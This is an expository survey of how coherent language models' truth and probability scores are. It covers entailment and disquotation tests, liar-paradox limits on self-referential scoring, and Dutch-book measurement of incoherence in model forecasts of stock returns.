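Matta and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on 1,500 two-step questions from a public collection called MuSiQue. A question of this type might be "In which city did the composer of *Fidelio* die?" The shorter version fills in the correct answer to the first step and asks only "In which city did Beethoven die?" Since the shorter question leaves less to get wrong, they expect a model to be at least as confident about it. (An appendix describes the shorter version as the *first* step, but the definitions and the discussion of the results both use the second.)

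The scores came from three readouts on one model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking: the probability it stated for its own answer, the token probability of "True" when it judged that answer, and the agreement among 16 sampled answers. For each readout, a question's score was the highest score that any of its sampled answers received.

When the score was the agreement among samples, the full question scored higher than the shorter one in 31.0% of cases. The reported figure was only 4.9% for the other two readouts, which mostly gave scores at the extremes.

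The low figure is a ceiling effect. If a scorer gives 1.0 to both questions, the full question can't score higher, and a scorer that always returned 1.0 would have no violations. Taking the highest of 16 scores makes this worse, because a single answer rated 1.0 puts the question at the ceiling.

Other results from the same study confirm that these readouts carried little useful information. On a set of simple factual questions, the stated probabilities for the different answers to a question should have added up to 1, but their sum was off by 5.055 on average, which can only happen if the model gave high scores to many incompatible answers. The stated probability was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 55.9% of the time, and the token probability 59.6% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Sample agreement was the most informative readout, at 82.5%, even though it had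 the most violations.

They ran a smaller version on other models and obtained violation rates from 14.3% for LLaMA-3.2-3B to 40.0% for LLaMA-3-8B. These rates are weak evidence about which model is more coherent, because the reported standard errors imply that each rests on only about 14 to 40 questions. The 14.3% is probably two violations out of 14.

### How much of the 31% could be noise?

Chance could account for many of the apparent violations. Suppose that in the long run, 70% of a model's answers to the full question would agree, as would 70% of its answers to the shorter one. The requirement then holds, but with only 16 answers to each question, the full question would still score higher about 42% of the time. If the long-run shares were 70% and 80%, it would score higher about 19% of the time.

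A coherent model could therefore produce a 31% rate if the confidence scores in most pairs were close together and away from the extremes. The rate would be much lower if the shorter questions were usually far easier, or if all 16 answers agreed on most of them. Matta and colleagues describe the drops in confidence as frequent and substantial, but they give no noise floor or tolerance for the 31.0%.

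The paper argues that its violations are not noise. When the number of samples increased from 4 to 16 on six models, calibration improved, while the differences between paraphrases grew from 0.438 to 0.508. But the paper doesn't report this check for entailment. Even if entailment violations also became more frequent with more samples, that would not rule out noise, because small samples produce more ties, and ties don't count as violations. In the example where both long-run shares are 70%, four samples per question give a false violation rate of about 35%, and 16 samples raise it to 42%.

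Repeating the experiment with two separate sets of 16 answers to the same question could settle this with little extra work. The share of questions on which the first set scored higher than the second would show how often noise alone produces a higher score.

### Does the full question entail the last step?

The more serious doubt is whether the pairs are entailments. Matta and colleagues say the dataset's construction guarantees that they are, because nobody can answer the full question correctly without getting the second step right.

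This test can record a violation even when the scores are coherent, because the shorter question relies on a fact that the model may score as unlikely. For example, a scorer might wrongly give a high score to "Mozart composed *Fidelio*" and a low one to "Beethoven composed *Fidelio*". If it also gives a high score to "Mozart died in Vienna", it might give 0.95 to "the composer of *Fidelio* died in Vienna" but only 0.6 to "Beethoven died in Vienna". Both claims are true and score above 0.5, but the test would record a violation of 0.35. The scores are still coherent, since the first claim entails the second only if Beethoven composed *Fidelio*, which the scorer rates as unlikely.

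The dataset guarantees only that Beethoven composed *Fidelio* in the actual world. Monotonicity requires B to be true in every possible case where A is true and to which the scorer gives any weight, including cases where someone else wrote the opera. The scorer in this example is wrong about music history, which is a different fault from incoherence.

Using both premises would repair the test. "Beethoven composed *Fidelio*" and "the composer of *Fidelio* died in Vienna" together entail "Beethoven died in Vienna", so Adams's bound for several premises applies. If the premises score 0.9 and 0.95, the conclusion has to score at least 0.85. Matta and colleagues already measured the model's confidence in the correct answer to the first step, for a separate test of whether the confidences in the two steps multiply to the confidence in the whole. A tester could use those numbers to count only the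 cases that break the bound.

Until someone does this, the 31.0% is best read as how often a model's answers agreed less on a question that should have been easier. How often the model was incoherent remains unknown. The result is still a problem for a developer who wants to use agreement to measure difficulty.

### Stronger evidence is not an entailment

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, mainly study whether language models rate good outcomes as too likely compared with bad ones, but they also include two tests of order. One has 50 items and checks whether a combination of two events scores above one of the events alone. The other has 96 items and presents the same situation with evidence of increasing strength, in four steps, to check whether the probability keeps moving in the expected direction. They call these the conjunction and dose-response tests. The English results for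 five models were:

| Model | Conjunction violations | Dose-response reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |

They treat both columns as violations of the axioms of probability, but only the conjunction items are entailments. No probability assignment can make "A and B" more probable than A.

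The dose-response items compare the probability of the same outcome under different evidence. Suppose a model gives a student a 60% chance of passing an exam after two practice tests and a 55% chance after five. The two numbers are coherent, though most people would expect the opposite order. Students who take five practice tests may tend to be the ones who are struggling. Someone who disputes the numbers has to appeal to facts about students rather than to logic.

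A reversal rate of about 30% may well mean that models use evidence badly. It may also come from noise, if a step on the ladder changes the answer by only a few points, or from items where the testers' expectation is debatable. None of these explanations implies that entailed claims score too low.

In three models tested in ten languages, conjunction violations ranged from 0% to 15% and reversals from 26% to 47%. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that post-training improves one-step coherence more readily than consistent reasoning over several steps. They may be right, but the number of steps is not the only difference between the tests, since logic fixes the answers only in the conjunction test.

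These models did well on conjunctions, but the sample was small. The rates in each language come from ten sets of questions and are all multiples of 5%, which would fit two comparisons per set. A rate of 5% could then be a single violation. GPT-5 did worse on the election survey, where it rated 18.8% of combined outcomes above one of their parts. The models and the questions both differed, so it isn't clear which explains the gap.

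### Checkers that split a text into small claims

Many fact-checkers split a text into small claims and score each one. The claim that the whole text is correct entails every claim in it, so the whole can't score higher than its lowest-scoring part.

Averaging the scores of a text's claims breaks this rule only when someone reads the average as the probability that the whole text is correct. If three claims score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, their average is 0.68, but the probability that all three are true is at most 0.20 and, by Adams's bound, at least 0.05. The average is a reasonable estimate of the share of claims that are true.

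Monotonicity also explains why deleting doubtful claims helps. The full text entails the shortened one, so removing a claim never lowers the probability that everything left is true. Mohri and Hashimoto used this in a 2024 method that scores each claim in a model's answer and deletes those below a cut-off. The user chooses a target, such as 90%, and the cut-off is set using answers that people have already checked. At least that share of shortened answers to new questions of the same kind will then contain no false claims.

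*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) shows that an argument can stop making sense when a step is deleted but a later step that depends on it is kept. In its example, a model must find two unknown coordinates, *p* and *q*, of points on a straight line. The model works out the slope in two ways, as −3/2 and as −9/(*p* − 2), and then writes "setting these equal", which leads to *p* = 8. Later it mistakenly gets *q* = −16.5 instead of −21.5, so its final sum is wrong too. The older method correctly deletes both errors, but it also deletes the second expression for the slope. The shortened answer still contains "setting these equal", but only one expression is left.

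Every remaining claim is true, and the scores may have been coherent. Coherence allows a conclusion to score higher than a premise that leads to it, so a cut-off can easily fall between the two and remove only the premise. Monotonicity guarantees that a program that keeps a claim also keeps whatever that claim entails by itself, but the program can still keep a conclusion and drop the reasons for it.

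Rubin-Toles and colleagues add that guarantee. They call an ordered list of claims *coherently factual* if each claim can be deduced from the earlier ones, together with the question and an accepted body of knowledge. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model splits an answer into claims and draws a graph of which claims depend on which.
2. Each claim gets a risk score, based on how rarely it appears in five alternative answers to the same question.
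3. For each possible cut-off, a program deletes the claims above it and then every claim that has lost something it depends on.
4. The researchers choose the cut-off using answers that people have checked, so that the remaining claims are coherently factual at the rate the user asked for.

On competition mathematics problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. The claims it kept were also more useful than those the older method kept. GPT's original error rate on these problems was 28%. When the researchers asked GPT to complete the answers filtered at the strictest setting, its error rate fell to 10% with their method but only to 26% with the older one.

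The method needs text that contains a chain of reasoning. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw the same graphs for biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles, presumably because a person's birthplace and job don't follow from each other. The graphs for reasoning depend on a language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments), which had difficulty with long answers. People also disagree about what counts as deducible, since a step obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild.

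In *SoK*, a review of 121 works on formal methods in fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) note that automated fact-checkers routinely produce justifications for their verdicts but have no stated criterion for when a justification is correct. They propose that the evidence should entail the justification.

### When a true conclusion misleads

A claim that follows from verified premises may still mislead readers. *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) criticises systems that translate a claim into formal logic and accept it if it follows from such premises. Suppose the only verified premise is "tariffs for France will go up 10%". It entails "tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%", because "A" entails "A or B". A logic-based checker would accept this second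 claim, but readers will tend to infer from it that tariffs for other countries *might* go up, which the evidence doesn't support.

Their other examples include "It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%", which follows from the same premise but suggests that tariffs might not go up. "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%" also follows in standard logic, but readers infer that lower interest rates would prevent the increase.

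As a remedy, Chan and colleagues propose that a language model list the inferences people are likely to draw from a claim. The checker would score the claim by the share of these inferences it can verify. The statement about France or other countries would score 0.75 if the checker could verify three of its four inferences. The plain statement about France might score 1, so the new scoring method would break entailment monotonicity by design.

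This doesn't count against monotonicity, because the proposed score doesn't measure the probability of truth. The sentence with "France or some other European countries" is true if tariffs for France go up, even if it is misleading. If someone takes the sentence to mean that increases are possible for both, then "tariffs for France will go up" no longer entails it, and the requirement doesn't apply to the pair. Either way, no example gives a reason to score a claim above something it entails when both scores are probabilities of truth.

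The argument does succeed against treating logical support as sufficient for approval. A checker could report two scores, one for truth and one for whether readers will draw false conclusions. With a single mixed score of 0.75, users couldn't tell a doubtful claim from a true but badly worded one. Chan and colleagues consider adding a further criterion to logical soundness but reject it, because a checker that required both would refuse inferences that people find perfectly acceptable, such as going from "it is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates by 0.5%" to "it is possible that it will not". This is a good objection to making logical soundness a condition for approval, but not to reporting the two scores separately.

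Chan and colleagues argue that developers should not train models to conform to formal logic, because such training could suppress the models' ability to predict what people will infer. A developer who wants coherent truth scores may want to reward that conformity, so the two goals conflict in training. Using separate models for scoring truth and predicting inferences would avoid the conflict, and one model might also learn both tasks if the prompt made clear which was wanted. Chan and colleagues propose their method without testing it, so there is no evidence yet on how large the conflict is.

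Their examples also matter for building entailment tests. People often read more into "and" than its logical meaning. "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her" suggests that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. This extra meaning strengthens the combined claim, which still entails each of its parts, so the pair remains usable. With "or", the extra meaning strengthens the *entailed* claim instead and can break the entailment. A tester who pairs "A" with "A or B", or with "it is possible that A", should therefore state in the question that the wording is meant literally.

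## Must "it is true that A" score the same as A?

For ordinary claims, "it is true that A" should score the same as A. A scorer that gives 0.8 to "the bridge opened in 1932" should also give 0.8 to "it is true that the bridge opened in 1932", because the two sentences are true in exactly the same cases. No published study seems to have measured whether adding "it is true that" by itself changes a scorer's output, although several have compared closely related scores. The requirement shouldn't apply to every claim, because some claims about their own truth make it impossible to satisfy.

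### A formal and a substantive demand

Disquotation can mean either of two demands on a scorer. The formal demand is that adding or removing "it is true that" leaves a claim's score unchanged. The substantive demand is that the score is high if the world is as the claim says and low if it isn't.

Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to both "the bridge opened in 1932" and "it is true that the bridge opened in 1932". If the bridge did open in 1932, the scorer meets both the formal and the substantive demand. If it opened in 1934, the scorer still meets the formal demand but fails the substantive one, because it has given 0.9 to two false sentences. The scores are the same in both cases, so a test cannot check the substantive demand without an answer key that gives the year the bridge opened.

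### How to test the phrase

A tester can put the same claim to a scorer in several forms:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | The bridge opened in 1932. |
| Truth phrase | It is true that the bridge opened in 1932. |
| Question | Did the bridge open in 1932? |
| Judgement on a quoted sentence | The sentence "The bridge opened in 1932" is true. |
| Paraphrase control | It was in 1932 that the bridge opened. |

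Entailment classifiers and truth probes accept the bare claim, but a language model needs an instruction, usually something like "Is the following claim true?" That instruction already contains the word under test, so the tester ends up comparing "is it true that A?" with "is it true that it is true that A?". Asking the plain question "A?" avoids this, because the tester can measure the probability of "yes" without mentioning truth.

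As in a negation test, the paraphrase measures how sensitive the scorer is to wording in general. Suppose the bare claim scores 0.80, the claim with "it is true that" added scores 0.70, and the paraphrase scores 0.77. Adding the phrase changed the score by 0.10 and paraphrasing changed it by 0.03, so only the difference of 0.07 is evidence of a problem with the phrase in particular. A single claim is weak evidence, so the tester has to average both changes over many claims, with several paraphrases of each, and compare them with the noise floor.

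A model might score "it is true that A" lower than A because it has learned how English speakers use the phrase. "It is true that the bridge opened in 1932" often prepares the reader for a "but", and "is it true that ...?" can suggest that the speaker has heard a rumour. The lower score would still be an error if the score is meant as a probability of truth.

The quoted form does not suggest that a "but" will follow, but quotation can change which day "today" refers to. If "The ferry runs today" is quoted from last week's newspaper, "today" means a day last week. Test sentences should therefore use names and dates instead of words like "I", "here" and "today".

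### Saying a claim and judging it true

The closest experiments compare how likely a language model is to say something with whether it judges the same thing true. Researchers call a mismatch a generator–validator gap. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that a model continues "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal", and compares it with the model's answer to "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?".

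For the small model Gemma-2-2B, the two scores (converted to log-odds) had a correlation of 0.76 on questions about categories. Some of that agreement arises because both scores tend to be higher for correct answers. Among correct categories alone, the correlation was 0.55, and among correct answers to quiz questions it was 0.19. In one case, the model's most likely continuation of a sentence about what kind of thing olives are was "fruit", but it answered "no" when asked whether it thought olives were fruit.

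Wording accounts for part of this. With three other pairs of prompts, the correlations for categories were 0.78, 0.68 and 0.54. These prompts changed both the sentence to complete and the question, so the results don't show what the words "is it true that" contribute.

A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean incoherence either. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, give the example of a question that asks for the name of a sudden blockage in the heart's blood supply. "Heart attack" and the medical term "myocardial infarction" are both correct and should both get a high truth score, but a model will say "heart attack" more often because it is the more common term. Similarly, a model asked to name a noble gas has seven correct answers to choose from and can't give them all a high probability.

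They work out how the two probabilities should be related for an idealised speaker who never gives an answer that it believes violates the request. Let V be the probability that an answer is correct, G the probability of giving it when asked for a correct answer, and W the probability of giving it when asked for an *incorrect* one. Then:

V / (1 − V) = (G / W) × r

Dividing by W corrects for how common the answer is. The factor r compares how readily the speaker gives this answer as a wrong answer, when it believes the answer is wrong, with how readily it gives it as a right answer, when it believes the answer is right. Nobody can observe r directly, so the paper's training method treats it as 1.

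Setting r to 1 is harmless for ranking answers to one question, as the method does, but not for producing probabilities. Suppose a speaker knows that exactly seven of the 118 chemical elements are noble gases, is 50% sure that xenon is one of them, and chooses at random among the elements that fit the request. G is then 0.5 × 1/7, or about 0.071, and W is 0.5 × 1/111, or about 0.0045. With r set to 1, the formula gives xenon a truth score of 0.94. The correct r is 7/111, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which gives a score of 0.5.

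The term "generator–validator gap" can also refer to a difference in accuracy. *UQ* (2025) tests language models on unsolved questions. It compares models' accuracy at answering with their accuracy at judging another model's answers, and finds that models that answer better do not always judge better. The comparison is irrelevant to disquotation because the answers and judgements come from different models.

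Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, come closer to testing the phrase itself. They measured how probable a claim is as a continuation of a text that announces a true statement, and of a text that announces a false one. Their data consist of 48,680 statements in eight languages, and they used 24 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of cases in which each score ranked a true statement above a false one, where guessing would achieve 50%:

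| Score | True statement ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Probability of the bare claim | 64% |
| Probability after announcing a true statement | 63% |
| Ratio of the probabilities after "true" and "false" announcements | 69% |
| Probability of answering "True" when asked to judge | 59% |
| Probability of "True" relative to "False" | 69% |

Announcing that a statement is true made almost no difference by itself. Comparing this with announcing that it is false helped, because the comparison cancels out whatever else makes a sentence probable, such as common words. But these percentages measure how well each score separates true statements from false ones, not whether a claim gets the same score with and without the announcement, so two scores could disagree on every claim and still have the same percentage.

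### Truth, belief and what one can sensibly say

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although it can be true. This is Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. By contrast, "It is raining, but it is not true that it is raining" cannot be true.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 language models whether 200 Moore-paradoxical sentences made sense. Overall, the models accepted them less often than ordinary sentences and more often than contradictions, as people do. In another version, the speaker was a pupil who read the first half aloud from a worksheet and then added "but I don't believe that". This raised acceptance by 40 percentage points when the models answered without reasoning and by 53 when they used reasoning. For ordinary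 sentences, the same change of setting raised acceptance by only 15 points without reasoning and 6 with it.

A speaker's purpose therefore affects whether a sentence is sensible to say, but not whether it is true. If a tester scored A by the model's willingness to say it, and "A is true" by the model's truth judgement, the two scores could differ for good reason. The question about olives needs similar care. "Are olives fruit?" suits a truth scorer better than "Do you think olives are fruit?", which is about what the model believes.

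### The liar sentence and the score of 0.5

So far, A has been a claim about bridges or olives. Now let L be the sentence "L is not true". The requirements fix its score:

1. t(L) = t("L is not true"). (they are the same sentence)
2. t("L is not true") = 1 − t("L is true"). (negation complementarity)
3. t("L is true") = t(L). (disquotation)
4. t(L) = 1 − t(L), so t(L) = 0.5. (from lines 1 to 3)

A scorer that returns only 1 or 0 can't satisfy this, but a graded scorer can. It may look as if graded scores had solved the paradox, but the weighted combinations behind the 0.5 tell a different story:

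| L | "L is true" | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | 0.5 |
| false | true | 0.5 |

L and "L is true" both score 0.5, as disquotation requires, and the scores are coherent. But the two sentences have opposite truth values in every row, so the T-schema instance "L is true if and only if L" scores 0. Equal scores for A and "A is true" are a weaker condition than the T-schema, and the scorer meets that weaker condition here only because the differences cancel out.

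A score of 0.5 also doesn't help with claims about the scorer itself. Suppose a program accepts all and only the claims that score above 0.5, and let M be the sentence "the scorer gives M a score of at most 0.5". The program gets M wrong whatever M scores. If M scores 0.5 or less, it is true but the program doesn't accept it, and if M scores higher, it is false but the program accepts it.

M doesn't contain the word "true", so excluding claims that use that word would not exclude M. The scorer can still easily meet the formal demand by giving M and "it is true that M" the same score. But it can't meet the substantive demand, and someone who sees M's score can work out that the score is wrong.

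### Tarski's undefinability theorem

Tarski turned the reasoning about the liar into a theorem about formal languages. If a language can express basic arithmetic, no formula in it can pick out exactly the true sentences of that same language. In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. Give every sentence a number, so that statements about numbers can serve as statements about sentences.
2. Suppose there is a formula True(*n*) that holds exactly when *n* is the number of a true sentence.
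3. Construct a sentence that is equivalent to "True(*k*) does not hold", where *k* is that sentence's own number. A general method does this for any formula.
4. The sentence is then true if and only if it is not true. This is a contradiction, so the formula True(*n*) can't exist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a definition of truth needs resources beyond those of the language it covers. That is why Tarski put "true" in a separate metalanguage.

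Arithmetic can describe what any computer program does, so "the scorer accepts sentence number *n*" can be written as a formula of arithmetic. By the theorem, no such formula picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Every scorer, however well trained, must therefore accept some false sentence of arithmetic or fail to accept some true one. This hardly matters to someone checking news reports.

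### Which claims can disquotation cover?

Logicians have proposed several ways to keep the T-schema without the contradiction. The simplest uses only instances in which A doesn't contain "true". Brocci and Leigh (2026), in *Minimising disquotational truth*, note that this is consistent but weak, since it lets us prove nothing new about arithmetic. It also excludes instances in which A is a harmless claim such as "'snow is white' is true".

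*Positive* disquotation allows A to contain "true" if the word is inside an even number of negations, counting zero as even. "'Snow is white' is true" therefore qualifies, but the liar sentence doesn't, because it has one negation. This restriction keeps classical logic, and when logicians also allow mathematical induction for statements about truth, the theory proves new theorems of arithmetic. The restriction also excludes "'snow is green' is not true". A scorer can still score that sentence, by complementarity, as 1 minus the score of "snow is green", but positive disquotation doesn't guarantee that adding a further "it is true that" leaves the score the same.

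In 1975 the philosopher Saul Kripke described a way of assigning truth values to sentences in stages. At first, no sentence counts as true or false. Sentences without the word "true", such as "snow is white", then get their values from the facts. "'Snow is white' is true" gets its value next, followed by sentences about that sentence, and so on until a further stage adds nothing. The liar sentence never gets a value, because it could get one only if it already had one.

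| Sentence A | No "true" in A | Positive | Kripke |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Snow is white" is true | left out | covered | true |
| "Snow is green" is not true | left out | left out | true |
| This sentence is true | left out | covered, but any score passes | no verdict |
| This sentence is not true | left out | left out | no verdict |

Kripke's approach covers more harmless claims than the other approaches, but it gives up classical logic. If a score is the probability that a sentence is true, the liar sentence and its negation both score 0 under this approach. Disquotation therefore holds, but complementarity fails because the two scores don't sum to 1.

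The paradox also tends to return in a new form. Weaver observes that for any truth predicate that covers only some sentences, there is a sentence which says that this predicate doesn't count it as true. The predicate can't cover that sentence, so what it says is correct. If we extend the predicate to cover it, we can construct another such sentence for the extended predicate.

### A probability function that describes itself

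Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a different way out at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects to approaches like Kripke's that the language has no way to test whether a sentence is undefined. Although a language can't contain its own truth predicate, they showed that it can contain a symbol P for the probabilities of its own sentences. The symbol obeys a *reflection principle*:

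If *a* < P(A) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(A) < *b*") = 1.

If the probability of A is strictly between two values, the function assigns probability 1 to the statement that it is. This principle replaces the T-schema, using probability instead of truth.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates it with this sentence, G: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%."

- If P(G) were 0.2, the principle would make the function certain that P(G) is below 0.3. That is what G says, so P(G) would have to be 1.
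- If P(G) were 0.4, the function would be certain that P(G) is above 0.3. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would have to be 0.
- Only 0.3 is left. The function is certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it gives only a 30% probability to P(G) being below 0.3.

The solution depends on the strict inequalities. If the function assigned probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is exactly 0.3, it would also assign probability 1 to G being false. So it can specify its own probabilities to any precision, but not always exactly.

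Yudkowsky acknowledged at the time that the proof shows only that such a function exists, not how to compute one. Later work found further limits. According to *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, every coherent function of this kind assigns all its probability to interpretations of arithmetic with extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. The reflection principle is also stated in a metalanguage, outside the function's own language. Such a function can assign probability 1 to its own coherence. But according to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*, it can't assign positive probability to the combination of its own coherence and a version of the principle stated in its own language.

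I don't think this result gives developers a way to score M, because it relies on the function leaving its own exact values uncertain, and a real scorer returns a single number that a user can read exactly. The result does suggest leaving a margin when testing claims about the scorer's own output. For example, the claim that the scorer gives the bridge sentence more than 0.5 is safe to test if that sentence scores 0.8, but not if it scores 0.501.

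### The restriction a practical scorer needs

The simplest restriction is enough to test disquotation. A tester can choose claims about bridges, rivers and elections that don't mention truth, falsity or the scorer, and then add "it is true that" once to each. These claims can't produce a liar sentence.

A deployed scorer can't be so selective, because people submit claims like "what the mayor said about the bridge is false". Filtering out claims that contain "true" or "false" would exclude this harmless one but miss "the last claim in this batch is wrong", which is a liar sentence if it is itself the last claim. Whether a sentence is paradoxical can depend on its position as well as its wording.

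A better rule is for the scorer to look up the statement that a claim refers to. If the mayor said that the bridge is safe, "what the mayor said is not true" amounts to "the bridge is not safe", and the two should get the same score. If her statement is about someone else's statement, the scorer has to look up that one too. Disquotation applies if every chain of references ends in claims that don't mention truth, which is roughly what logicians mean by calling a sentence grounded. If a chain leads back to the claim it started from, or depends on the score that the scorer is about to give, the scorer should return no score and report the reason.

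## How is incoherence across many related claims measured and repaired?

Researchers measure incoherence across many claims by treating the scores as betting prices and calculating the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. In a 2026 test of fifteen language models, this profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked. Incoherence is fairly easy to repair because a program can always replace incoherent scores with nearby coherent ones. In several experiments, however, this improved consistency but not accuracy.

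### Conflicts that no pair of claims reveals

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each voted yes or no on a proposal, and a scorer gives 0.2 to each of these claims:

- Anna and Ben voted the same way.
- Ben and Carla voted the same way.
- Anna and Carla voted the same way.

Any two of these claims can be true or false in any combination, so testing them in pairs would find nothing wrong. But with only two ways to vote, at least two of the three people must vote the same way, so at least one claim must be true. The three scores should therefore add up to at least 1, and they add up to 0.6. The three exclusive labels that each scored 0.38 had a similar fault.

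Testing every group of three claims would catch the inconsistency in this example but not in a larger version of it. If five people sit in a ring, and each pair of neighbours has a claim that they voted the same way, then any combination of true and false verdicts on four of the claims is consistent. A conflict can appear only when all five claims are scored together. A general measure therefore has to use all the scores at once.

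### Scores as betting prices

A score of 0.7 for a claim is treated as the price at which the scorer will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the scorer also gives the negation 0.6, a bettor can sell it both tickets for 1.30. Exactly one ticket pays out, which costs the bettor 1, so the bettor keeps 0.30 whether or not the claim is true. In the voting example, the bettor buys all three tickets for 0.60 and collects at least 1. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

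De Finetti proved that a finite set of scores allows no Dutch book if and only if it is coherent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that because the theorem holds in both directions, no further test can show scores that allow no Dutch book to be incoherent. A single calculation therefore checks the scores against negation, entailment, additivity and every other consequence of the probability axioms for those claims.

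For truth scorers, the profit is useful because it measures how far the scores are from being coherent.

### Calculating the guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, find the best Dutch book with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. It works as follows:

1. List the claims, which they call events, with their scores p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ.
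2. List the *atoms*, which are the most detailed outcomes that the events can distinguish.
3. Build a matrix M of zeros and ones, where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in atom j.
4. Let bᵢ be the stake on event i, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The bettor's profit in atom j is the sum of bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all events.
5. Choose the stakes that make the *smallest* of these profits as large as possible, while their sizes add up to at most 1.

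Without the limit on stakes, a bettor could double any guaranteed profit by doubling every bet. The largest guaranteed profit within the limit is zero exactly when the scores are coherent.

In one of their examples, a model estimated where a stock's return would fall the next day. The return, z, is divided by the standard deviation of the previous 60 daily returns. Three of the model's scores conflict:

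| Event | Score | z from −1 to 0 | z from 0 to 1 | Any other z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z is between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| z is between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| z is between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The scores for the two parts add up to 0.7833, 0.0334 less than the score for their union. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each part, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the union for 0.2722. Whatever the stock does, the payments cancel out, and the bettor keeps about 0.0111.

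This profit equals the distance from the stated scores to the nearest coherent ones, where distance means the largest change to any single score. Here, raising both parts by 0.0111 and lowering the union by 0.0111 makes the scores coherent. Smaller changes would not work, because the three changes must add up to 0.0334.

Suppose some coherent set of scores differs from the stated scores by at most *d* on every claim. If the coherent scores are used as prices, every set of bets has an average profit of zero, with the atoms weighted by the matching probabilities. Changing each price by at most *d* changes that average by at most *d* per unit of stake. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average, so it is also at most *d* per unit of stake. The other half of the proof uses the minimax theorem from game theory to show that some set of bets reaches this limit when *d* is the smallest such distance.

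For a claim and its negation, the guaranteed profit is half the difference between 1 and the sum of the two scores. Scores of 0.7 and 0.6 sum to 1.3, so the profit is 0.15, which is also the smallest possible error of the worse score. For the votes, the profit is 0.4/3, or about 0.133.

The measured incoherence depends on which claims the tester includes, and adding claims can raise it but never lower it. It is also hard to compute for large sets, because each new claim can double the number of atoms, and twenty unrelated claims have over a million. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) explains that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set. Checking all groups up to a fixed size remains feasible, but as the ring of voters shows, it can miss conflicts that appear only in larger groups.

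### Fifteen models forecasting stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar applied the linear program to 100 cases, each pairing one stock with one date between August and December 2025. They gave the models the previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. Cut-offs at −1, 0 and 1 divide the next day's return into four ranges, which combine to form 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events. The researchers asked about each event in a separate session.

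The average guaranteed profit was 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, with the other 13 models in between. To make Mistral's 14 scores coherent in an average case, at least one of them would have to change by about 0.2. Rounding explains almost none of this incoherence, since the models gave scores to four decimal places, and rounding at that precision can produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

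Accuracy varied much less, with mean squared errors from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. More capable models may simply do better at both, so this doesn't show that coherence makes a model accurate. Several models also learned from text published after the test dates, which may have improved their accuracy.

The researchers then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B. When they described two stocks and added 16 joint events, such as both returns falling in the lowest range, the profit rose by 0.0024. Because extra events can raise the profit but never lower it, they also compared sets of equal size. In a "linked" set, four joint events make up one of the single-stock events, so their scores must add up to its score. A "dispersed" set has the same number of joint events, but they don't complete any such sum. Profit was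 higher for the linked sets than for the dispersed ones, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. These differences are small, but the model's starting profit was only 0.0021.

Irrelevant remarks in the prompt had a larger effect and could raise incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came from notes that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" or that the user felt optimistic. Even notes about drinking coffee or a phone battery at 70% raised incoherence significantly. This is probably because such remarks pull the scores for an event and its opposite in the same direction, so the two scores add up to more than 1.

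Relevant information did not reliably help either. Telling the model how many of the past returns fell in each range made it more coherent, but instructing it to count them itself and start from those proportions made it much less coherent. These findings come from one type of question and one model, which the researchers chose for the detailed tests partly because it had looked especially coherent in early trials.

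### Does incoherence predict error?

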